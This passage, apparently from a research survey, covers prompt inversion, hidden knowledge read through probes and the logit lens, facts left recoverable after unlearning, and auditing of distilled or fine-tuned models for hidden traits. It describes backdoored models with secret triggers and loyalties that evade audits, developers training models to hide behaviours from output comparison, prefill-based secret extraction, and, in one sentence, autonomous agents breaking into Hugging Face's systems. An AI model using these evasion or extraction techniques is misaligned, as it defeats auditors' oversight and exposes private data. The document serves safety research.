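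Random sampling is a weak defence at ordinary settings. In one test, Ye and colleagues recovered about 7% of prompts exactly at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and 4.6% at a temperature of 2. BLEU fell more or less steadily as prompts got longer.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, use a simpler method. They generate text with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model from scratch to predict each previous token. Given a reply, the new model works backwards from it to predict the prompt. It needs only one reply and no logprobs or weights. After fine-tuning on 400 real prompts, it scored 65% for "exact match" on Qwen3-0.6B Chat, compared with 25% for output2prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat it scored only 17%.

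The 65% "exact" score isn't comparable with the 51% for PILS, because it must measure something more lenient than recovery of whole prompts. A prompt recovered exactly has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the share of prompts recovered exactly. But the average F1 here is 64%, below the 65% "exact" score, and output2prompt's is 21%, below its "exact" score of 25%. The test also used only 100 prompts, each about 25 to 30 tokens long.

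A large collection of replies produced under one system prompt contains much more information than a single reply. Hu and colleagues prove that, on average over such replies, no other system prompt predicts them as well as the true one. If p* is the distribution of replies under the true prompt and p the distribution under a guess, the average prediction error is

error = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the replies, which doesn't depend on the guess. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

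One test used the number lists from subliminal learning, which are written by a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to love an animal. The method adjusts a set of input vectors until the model predicts the numbers well, then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, though its wording differed from the original. The average prediction error was 0.437 with the recovered prompts, 0.410 with the true ones and 0.523 with none. Since the true prompts fit better, the numbers contained more information about them than the search extracted. The method needs the model's weights, and each run used 10,000 replies.

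### Why exact recovery is hard

Someone who has the hidden states at every position of a prompt can easily recover the prompt exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, taking about 28 seconds each. It also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from two larger models whose weights had been rounded to four bits, a case the proof doesn't cover.

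Recovering a 20-token GPT-2 prompt one token at a time takes at most about a million trials, because each position has 50,257 candidates and the earlier tokens are already known. Someone with only the last state, or the probabilities computed from it, can't check tokens one at a time, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. Searching over arbitrary input vectors avoids going through those prompts, but *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an input found this way can reproduce a model's outputs without resembling the original text.

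A trained inverter avoids the search by learning which prompts people tend to write. This is probably why it performs poorly on unfamiliar prompts and rare names. On Anthropic's prompts, the first inverter's guesses averaged 39.5 tokens, while the true prompts averaged 17.9.

Checking a guessed prompt is much easier than finding the right one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes an algorithm that recomputes the hidden states as it goes. After a wrong token, the accumulated mismatch ends up about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery, so the algorithm can detect its own failures. Someone recovering a prompt from output probabilities could similarly submit the guess to the same model and compare the new probabilities with the original ones. Rounding and server noise would make the comparison less exact, but a question about Salinger should produce visibly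 different probabilities from one about Steinbeck.

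## Knowledge a language model holds but does not state

Prompt inversion recovers text that a model has just processed. A model also stores facts from its training. It can answer a question wrongly while some of its intermediate states, or even output probabilities, favour the right answer. Testing for this requires a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on the single answer the model gives.

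### Ranking answers instead of giving one

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. They compute a score from the model for each of a question's right answers and for some plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

K depends on the choice of score. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may use any of its intermediate states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

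The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For the "True" column, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the word "True". The last column comes from a linear probe on the model's state after it had processed the question and the answer.

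| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of them, so K is 3/8 by this measure. The model will usually answer "BMW", yet the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

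### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of this size roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

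The best external score in every case was the probability of "True", so someone who reads only outputs can find some of this knowledge by asking the model to check an answer instead of producing one. The outputs may contain more of it, because a complete set of logits normally determines the final hidden state. A probe on those logits would count as an external score and could match any linear probe on that state. The 40% is therefore only the gap between one probe and three simple scores.

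For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. With only six candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put both right answers on top one time in 15. Luck matters less for questions with many different wrong answers.

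Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Accuracy rose to 32% when the researchers also added the right answer to any pool that lacked it. Counting right answers can therefore understate a model's knowledge, even over a thousand attempts.

The same problem appears in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and concluded that the frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in its test but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. Reasoning before answering cut the failure rate to 11 or 12%. Recall failures, rather than missing facts, accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

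### Errors at the first token

Many of these errors happen when the model chooses the first token of its answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them write the rest. On English questions with answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate.

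The ordinary output probabilities partly predict which errors the cue will correct. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third of those in which that token had ranked below the top thousand.

However, a first token also provides information about the answer. Someone who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that had the same type of answer, and tested the model on each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely choices. If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue both beginnings with equal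 confidence. Four models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

This is good evidence that the models recognise some answers they fail to produce, but the preference is modest and doesn't help much in finding the answer. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually continued its own wrong beginning more confidently than the right one.

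### Reading intermediate states through the output head

A model may come close to an answer in its middle layers and then move away from it. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes a simple way to look for this, called the logit lens. It applies the model's output head to an intermediate state as if it were the final one. This gives a full set of token probabilities at every layer, without any additional training.

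An invented model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Spain", (0, 1) for "Italy" and (−1, −1) for "dummy". Someone has edited the model to answer "dummy" to a question whose true answer is Spain.

| After layer | State | Logits for Spain, Italy, dummy | Probability of "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 49% |
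| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 88% |
| 3 (final) | (−2, −1) | −2, −1, 3 | 0.7% |

In the real output, "Spain" comes last of the three. Through the lens, it is the clear favourite after layer 2.

The lens reads every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates, which isn't always true. Suppose layer 2 stored its two numbers in the opposite order and layer 3 swapped them back. The state after layer 2 would then be (1, 3), and the lens would show "Italy", though the model's computation would be the same. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and reports that the logit lens was unreliable on two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this with its learned translations. Neither lens shows much of what lies in directions that the unembedding nearly erases, so failing to see a fact through either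 lens is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

### Facts that were meant to be deleted

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the logit lens to check whether facts deleted from a model could still be recovered. They took 587 facts that GPT-J, an older open-weight model, could state correctly, and for each one edited the model's weights so that it would answer "dummy". They then collected up to 20 candidate answers, using either the highest-ranked tokens from several layers or the tokens whose probability changed most between layers. The candidates included the deleted answer up to 38% of the time, and a single guess was right 18% of the time. On another set of facts, with an editing method that spreads the change over several layers, 20 candidates included the answer 89% of the time.

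Rewording the question and sampling 20 text answers recovered 29% of the facts in the first set without reading intermediate states. Patil and colleagues also tried a stronger deletion method, which makes the lens's probabilities as even as possible at several layers. This cut the success of the lens attacks from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording still worked 28% of the time, so the edit mostly blocked the lens while leaving other ways to extract the answer.

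For some questions, though, such as those whose answer is a country, a model that had never learned the fact might still include the right answer among 20 guesses. A better comparison is a model trained without the deleted facts.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned a model until it had memorised everything. They then applied several unlearning methods, which train the model further to try to remove chosen facts.

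Some unlearning methods lower the probability of the private answer, which can push the correct characters below all the others. Suppose a model that never saw a postcode gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. After unlearning, a model that did see it might give the correct digit 0.001% and each of the others about 11%. Someone who knows the method can then find the correct digit by choosing the least likely one.

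Hu and colleagues chose the least likely character at each step, allowing only letters or digits where the format required them. With one unlearning method, the model's ordinary replies contained no postcodes, but the least likely characters matched about 97% of the characters in the deleted postcodes. The test covered only five people's postcodes, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. The basic finding is much more convincing because, for a model trained without those postcodes, choosing the least likely characters did no better than its ordinary answers.

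Another method trains the model to refuse. With this method, the right answer still ranked near the top once the researchers ignored every token that couldn't be part of an answer. For years of birth, the error score fell from 0.82 to 0.03. Negative preference optimization (NPO) was more resistant, but a wider search still found traces of the postcodes and insurance numbers. These attacks require the scores of particular unlikely tokens, which a list of the top 20 tokens often leaves out.

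Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that unlearning can also leave a fact in the hidden state while removing its effect on the output probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so a fact stored only in a direction that shifts all the logits equally does not affect the output, however clearly the hidden state encodes it.

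The theorem doesn't establish that real unlearning works this way, so they also trained a new output head on each layer of several unlearned models. When asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new head on its 28th layer gave the right year, 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each head on 80% of the supposedly forgotten material and tested it on the rest. This prevents the head from memorising the test answers, but related questions in the training portion could still help it. One of their test sets has 400 questions about only 20 fictitious authors, so a split by question would usually put the same author in both portions.

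Their results from ordinary sampling don't have this problem. On a set of news articles, NPO reduced the model's score for reproducing the text word for word from 56 to 0.3, but a score for leakage over 64 sampled answers fell only from 96 to 91. Checking one answer per question would therefore have greatly overstated how much the model had forgotten, and we can see this from the sampled answers without looking at the model's intermediate states.

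### Models trained to keep a secret

In the deletion experiments, the researchers know the fact and check whether traces of it remain, whereas experiments with secret-keeping models test whether someone who doesn't know the secret can find it.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models that each give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", but never say it. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, so each model had to infer its word. The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts, across 20 models with different words.

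| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% |
| Use more devious prompts | 17.5% |
| Begin the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| Do the same after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Let another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% |

The lens works here because the model has to represent the word to hint at it. But the lens had five guesses per attempt in the last row, and another model did better just by reading the hints.

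*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, added two other kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt. Another gives advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that it knows the user's sex. Writing the beginning of the model's reply, or making it continue the user's side of the conversation, revealed these two secrets more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and other internal methods helped less, but they were better than guessing from the model's reply alone.

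To check that the internal methods were detecting the secret, the researchers applied them to the original models, before they were trained to keep secrets. The methods gave almost no help there, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

The internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse to answer a direct question without retrieving the secret. The secret is still in the model's weights but may be absent from its internal states during the refusal, in which case the logits can't reveal it either. A method that makes the model use the secret avoids this problem.

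Cywiński and colleagues also report that an earlier draft overstated how well the internal methods worked on the word game, because they had trained the models on narrow data that biased the models' states towards the secret. Mixing in ordinary conversations reduced the problem. The word-game results in the table may be overstated for the same reason, since the study they come from describes training only on game conversations.

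To avoid relying on artificial secrets, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied Chinese models that censor political topics (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes answered correctly, which indicates that they had the relevant knowledge.

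The most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, to show it examples of truthful answers, and to fine-tune it for honesty on other subjects. Asking the same model whether its answer was true detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate and needed less compute. No method removed every falsehood. The strongest methods for getting true answers also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

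In both the artificial and the censored models, the best methods for extracting the knowledge worked by changing what the model wrote. Internal methods were more competitive at judging existing answers, as the probe did in the Volvo example.

### Heads that predict several tokens ahead

A model's hidden state may also contain information about text the model has yet to write. Some models have extra heads that try to predict this text. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each extra head computes a new state from the ordinary hidden state, then applies the same unembedding matrix as the main head. The main head predicts the next token, and the first extra head predicts the one after that. Developers use these predictions as drafts to speed up generation, since the main model can check several of them at once.

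The accuracy of a head trained to predict later tokens gives a rough lower limit on how predictable those tokens are from the current hidden state. A model trained without such heads may not contain the same information, because training them also changes the backbone. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) describes a method intended to enrich the hidden states.

*Future Lens* (2023) tested whether later tokens can be predicted from the hidden states of an existing model. Its two main methods predicted the token after next more accurately than a baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together. The more accurate method worked best on middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. So some information about later text may be harder to find in the final logits than in earlier states.

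Random sampling also limits how well any head can predict later tokens. If a model is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles", its state before sampling can't show which one will be sampled. Heads that predict separately might combine the two into "New Angeles". *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reduces such mismatches by letting each prediction depend on the token chosen just before it.

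Accuracy usually falls quickly with distance. In a test of 20 prompts, *CHERRY* (2026) found that the model accepted 33% of its extra heads' proposals one token ahead, 10% two tokens ahead and 5% three tokens ahead. These rates are weak evidence of what the hidden state contains, because the 33% rate suggests that the extra heads read it poorly. By the paper's formula, one token ahead is the next token, which a model's main head already predicts from its hidden state.

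### Whether the probe learned the answer itself

A trained head or probe could also overestimate a model's knowledge by supplying information the model lacks. With enough training questions, for instance, a probe might learn which company makes which bus. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes chose the right option more often than the models did. This could mean that the models knew more than their answers showed, or that the probes had learned something about the test from its labelled examples.

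Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training their probe on separate questions and checking that these didn't reveal the test answers. The probe is also linear, which leaves it little room to store facts. It could still have learned general signs of a good answer, such as "Volvo Buses" sounding like a manufacturer. Running the same procedure on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much such signs contribute.

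Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting easy questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that probes on one model's states could often predict another model's errors about as well as probes on that model's own states. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where they differed, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The ranking test avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

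A probe that reads only what the model has stored may still not detect whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a question is strongly associated with a wrong answer, models produce some false answers by nearly the same internal process as true ones. A probe may then respond to the strength of the association. The probe ranked the Volvo answers correctly despite the model's strong link between "B58" and BMW, but if a model has thoroughly learned a common mistake, the same kind of probe could well rank the mistake first.

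## Whether outputs can serve as evidence in an audit

In the experiments on deleted facts and secret words, the researchers could check their results because they knew the answer. An auditor usually doesn't. The auditor wants to know whether a model has some trait that its developer hid or never noticed, such as a bias towards one company's products or a habit of agreeing with false claims. The case for looking in the outputs goes like this:

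1. Training a trait into a model changes its outputs, even on inputs that have nothing to do with the trait.
2. An auditor can tell this change from chance and from the effects of harmless training.
3. So if the auditor finds the change, the model probably has the trait.

Finding nothing in these outputs doesn't show that the model is probably clean, because they could reveal most traits but not the one that matters.

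Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait, and uses a test that wrongly flags 7% of clean models. If the test catches 99% of such traits, a flag raises the chance to about 61% and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. If the test catches only 7% of them, it flags models with and without the trait equally often, so either result leaves the chance at 10%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the test catches that kind of trait.

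Madl studied traits that pass from a teacher to a student during distillation, and found that whether an audit can use outputs as evidence of a trait depends on which part of the network carries it.

### Predicting transfer before training

The first test runs before the student has learned anything. Coverage is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step, d, and the total change in the teacher's weights during its own training, Δ:

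coverage = (d · Δ) / (|d| |Δ|)

In the earlier example with two weights, the teacher moved by (3, 1). The first noise image alone would move the student by (5, 10), which gives a coverage of 0.71. The two images together would move it by (15, 5), exactly the teacher's direction, so the coverage would be 1.

Real networks have far more weights and far lower coverage, but small differences in coverage still matter. In the digit experiments that mixed two kinds of noise, coverage rose only from 0.012 to 0.042 while the students' accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. Across all 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between coverage and accuracy was 0.95, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The size of the first step had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with accuracy, so the step's direction matters more than its size.

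Madl then chose five new kinds of noise and wrote down a predicted accuracy for each before training any students on them. The predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. Guessing the average accuracy every time would have missed by about 15 points on the original 54. The five included the successful prediction for high-pass noise, which contradicted Madl's own expectation.

This is strong evidence for small digit classifiers. But coverage can't be measured from outputs alone, because computing Δ requires the teacher's weights from before and after training, which an outside auditor rarely has.

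### Why coverage fails for single words

Coverage is much less useful for the language-model experiment in which a preference for "seven" reached the student through words like "six" and "eight". This transfer doesn't depend on the shared starting weights that coverage relies on. When Madl started the student from a separately trained version of Pythia, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, yet the preference transferred slightly more strongly. In eight combinations of teacher strength and training method, sharing the teacher's starting weights never increased the transfer, and an auditor who took low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong every time.

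Oddly, coverage can still correlate with transfer here. Among 50 tokens in Pythia-1B, coverage ranked tokens whose preference transferred above tokens whose preference didn't in 94% of pairs. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the figure was 49%, about chance.

Madl distinguishes three standards for a test. A predictive test gives scores that correlate with transfer in the cases examined. A mechanistic test measures something that transfer depends on, so changing it changes transfer. A deployable test has a fixed cut-off with a known rate of missed traits, which holds for unfamiliar traits and possibly for other models. Coverage is both predictive and mechanistic for the digit classifiers. For single words, it is only predictive in Pythia and neither in Qwen. None of the tests Madl tried before training was deployable for a language model.

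One failed replacement measure shows the risk of relying on small samples. It scored each word by how much its row in the unembedding matrix overlaps with its neighbours' rows. Madl first tested it on Qwen with six hand-picked pairs of equally common words, and in every pair the word with more overlap transferred more. With 50 words chosen without regard to overlap, the score ranked them correctly only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Much of the research on hidden traits also uses a few hand-picked words or animals, so its results could easily fail in the same way.

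An auditor could also examine the training data. Reading a teacher's lists of numbers won't reveal its preference for owls, but a model's response to the lists might. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave teachers an animal preference by adding a steering vector to their intermediate states. They then calculated how training on the teachers' numbers would shift the original model, and the average shift correlated with the vector. This is promising, but they already had the vector for comparison. An auditor would need a list of candidate vectors or a way to interpret the shift on its own.

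### Scanning the finished model

Single-word preferences are much easier to find after training. Even when the training targets leave out "seven", the finished student gives it an unusually high probability. Madl's scan runs the student on neutral prompts and looks for the token whose probability is most abnormally high. The scan doesn't require the teacher or any knowledge of the trait.

A scan of a whole vocabulary will flag some tokens by chance. If each of 50,000 tokens had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking suspicious, a clean model would still have about 50 suspicious tokens. To account for this, Madl trained 30 placebo students with no planted trait, recorded the score of the most abnormal token in each, and set the threshold so that only about 5% of those maximum scores would exceed it. The false alarm rate among placebo students was 6.7%. Madl also scanned 60 students with a planted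 preference, and the scan ranked a student with a preference above a placebo 99.9% of the time. Some of these students gave the favoured token a probability of only about 0.0002. The favoured token was among the five most suspicious tokens in 80% of cases, and all the misses involved the same token.

For preferences of this kind, then, both premises of the argument hold up well, and a clean scan is quite informative too.

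A raised probability can also come from harmless training. When Madl compared a released chat model, OLMo 2 1B, with its base model, the tokens that stood out included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid", which reflect ordinary training in how to answer questions. The placebo students need the same harmless training as the suspect, or the auditor will flag the effects of that training instead of the trait.

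The scan could also point to the wrong trait. For Zhao and Zhong's vermilion teacher, for example, it might have flagged "red".

### A behaviour with no telltale word

The student that learned to agree with false claims is a harder case. Madl measured how much more its agreement rose for false claims than for true ones, so a student that had only become more likely to say "yes" to any claim would score zero. A general habit of agreeing therefore can't fully explain the 63% of the teacher's effect that the student acquired.

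Madl reports that conditional behaviours like this one evaded all four kinds of audit in the paper:

- **Coverage:** It was slightly positive, at about 0.06, but hardly varied between training sets, so it couldn't serve as a threshold.
- **Scanning and editing:** The scan flagged the student as abnormal, but no single token represented the behaviour. Editing the rows of the most suspicious tokens left the behaviour unchanged.
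- **Blocking any trait:** A general change to the unembedding matrix, meant to work without knowing the trait, ruined the model before it removed even a preference for a single word. It also targets a route that the agreement behaviour mostly doesn't use.
- **Drawing the behaviour out:** Madl tried this on a related model, trained to approve restricted requests only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The test searched for an input that would make the model approve them without the trigger. In Gemma-3-1B, the model with the hidden rule had a compliance score of 0.31, against an average of 0.78 for clean models.

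The last result is rather alarming because the test made the model with the hidden rule look safer than the clean ones. In a second model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the version with the hidden rule scored within the normal range.

"Evaded" is slightly too strong for the scan, which did show that something was unusual. The failures also came from tests that didn't target a specific behaviour. Anyone who suspected the student of agreeing with false claims could have checked by making some, which is how Madl measured the behaviour. The hidden rule is harder to test for directly, because the tester also needs the trigger.

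A clean scan is therefore good evidence against a preference for a single word, but almost no evidence against a hidden rule. In the earlier example, it would lower the auditor's probability of a single-word preference from 10% to nearly zero and leave the probability of a hidden rule at about 10%.

These are one researcher's results on fairly small models. The agreement experiments used about 20 test facts and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the restricted requests were harmless stand-ins. Madl claims only that these tests failed, not that such behaviours are undetectable. Even so, a few well-controlled failures are enough to refute the general claim that a trait is absent whenever tests find no trace of it.

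### Comparing a model with its base

Instead of training placebo students, an auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this using only logits. The method runs both models on about 1,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token is listed. For instance, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may slightly favour "cake" even in passages about other subjects.

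The most demanding test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list of tokens, and a single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The results depended on the choice of text. For example, Spanish or multilingual passages brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about colour words in Spanish answers.

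Some of the matches are generous. The token "math" counts as a match for the belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which nobody would guess from "math" alone. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of beliefs to compare the tokens with. So a third of the beliefs left a visible hint, but an auditor starting from the tokens would probably work out fewer.

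In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the same method on five planted behaviours in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a rare string or a mention of classical music. One made the model bring up whales. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any method they tried, including methods that read intermediate states or weights. It didn't need the triggers, because the behaviours had leaked slightly into the model's predictions on ordinary text. However, the researchers scored each method by how high it ranked a word like "whale", and a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

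For each model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent discoveries turned out to be false. One method searched the weights for the trigger and often ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model where the trigger did nothing. The method had found what the model learned to notice, which doesn't establish that the model has a hidden behaviour. As far as they know, nobody had tested these comparison methods against such controls before, so earlier successes may include false alarms.

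### What logprobs add to text

All these tests need more than the text of a reply. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access helps by training small networks to detect lies told by four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The table shows how often a detector trained on 3,000 conversations scored a lie higher than an honest reply. Guessing would give 50%.

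| What the detector sees | Average over four models |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 86% |
| Text and a summary of the logprobs | 90% |
| Text, logprob summary and one late intermediate state | 98% |

The benefit of logprobs ranged from nearly nine percentage points for Mistral to less than one for Gemma. Outputs can also reveal more than the table shows, because the detector received only eight numbers about the probabilities, such as their average logarithm, but 256 numbers from the intermediate state. With a complete set of logits, an auditor might close much of the gap.

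The detectors did far worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. Even with access to several intermediate states, they averaged only 67%, compared with 99% on the familiar kind. In one of the new tests, models gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. On that test, detectors with logprobs did better than those that also had intermediate states, which fell to about chance for two models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the detectors overfit to the lies they had seen. Here too, a negative result is informative only about lies similar to those in the training set.

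More access to a model's internals doesn't always help an audit. Goyal and colleagues also estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. Looking inside the classifiers made little difference to the estimates, but querying them more helped a lot. That makes sense, because this kind of unequal treatment is a property of the outputs.

Access to probabilities is especially useful for producing examples of rare behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) runs a model twice at each step, once normally and once with instructions to show the behaviour, and favours tokens that are likely both times. Suppose the model normally gives two possible next words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the instructed version gives them 10% and 90%. Multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling gives about 21% and 79%, so the second word becomes the likely choice even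 though the normal model would usually pick the first.

In one test, researchers searched for replies from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that encouraged self-harm. Another model rated how strongly each reply did so. The average rating was 51% when they sampled repeatedly and kept the best reply, 66% for the best method that changed only the user's messages, and 99.5% for the mixing method. The normal model gave the mixing method's replies a per-token probability at least as high as that of the replies from repeated sampling.

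This is good evidence that the model can produce such replies, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would see one, because the search is designed to favour them. The auditor also has to describe the behaviour before starting the search.

### What the auditor doesn't know, and what the developer does

Knowing what to look for can help auditors more than better access to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) concerns models that secretly favour a particular person or group under a narrow condition. Five text-based methods never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition. Detection improved modestly once they knew whom the model favoured.

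Even with both facts, the results were hard to interpret. The smallest model with the secret loyalty showed it in 40% of test conversations, while a model of the same size without the loyalty produced loyal-looking replies in 70%. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could easily have mistaken ordinary behaviour for proof of the loyalty.

An auditor who can fine-tune the model may also be able to bring out hidden behaviours without the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples did this in controlled settings, but it leaves comparisons with other methods to future work.

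Outside auditors often can't run any of these tests on commercial models, because the developer may not have released the base model or may not return logprobs. Even a serious incident doesn't guarantee access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days and couldn't query the main model involved.

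Comparing outputs is also less reliable when the developer expects the test. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a developer can train a model to behave like its base on ordinary text while keeping the hidden behaviour, and that comparing outputs or intermediate states then mostly fails. Comparing weights still worked, but other changes could hide the behaviour from that method, and no single method withstood both kinds of concealment. Output comparison is therefore better suited to finding behaviour that arose by accident than behaviour a developer is trying to hide.

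The developer may also control what the auditor sees. Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that answers an auditor's query with its model's genuine response to a different input. Their detector did no better than chance when it saw only a small classifier's yes-or-no answers. Seeing logits helped a little and seeing internal layers helped more, presumably because a false answer is harder to reconcile with the input when the auditor can see the intermediate steps.

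## Whether the leakage is a privacy or security threat

The outputs that help an auditor find a planted behaviour can also help someone reconstruct a hidden prompt or learn something private about a patient. But not every leak is a threat. If a chatbot's logits reveal the size of a cylinder in a picture, nobody is worse off, because the person reading the logits usually supplied the picture.

Four questions help to decide whether a leak is a threat:

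1. Who can read the output, and did they already have the information?
2. How much do they learn beyond what they could have inferred anyway?
3. Whom does this harm?
4. Do today's interfaces give them enough of the output to do it?

The table applies these questions to the main kinds of leakage.

| What leaks | Who could exploit it | What they gain | Who could be harmed | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
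| Attributes of an input | Someone who receives scores for another person's data | A lot from hundreds of logits, little from one or two | The person the data describes | Rarely through a public chatbot, easily where a system stores or shares scores |
| Training records | Someone who has a record and can get probabilities for it | Whether the model trained on the record, mostly for unusual ones | People in the training data | Sometimes, with a lot of effort |
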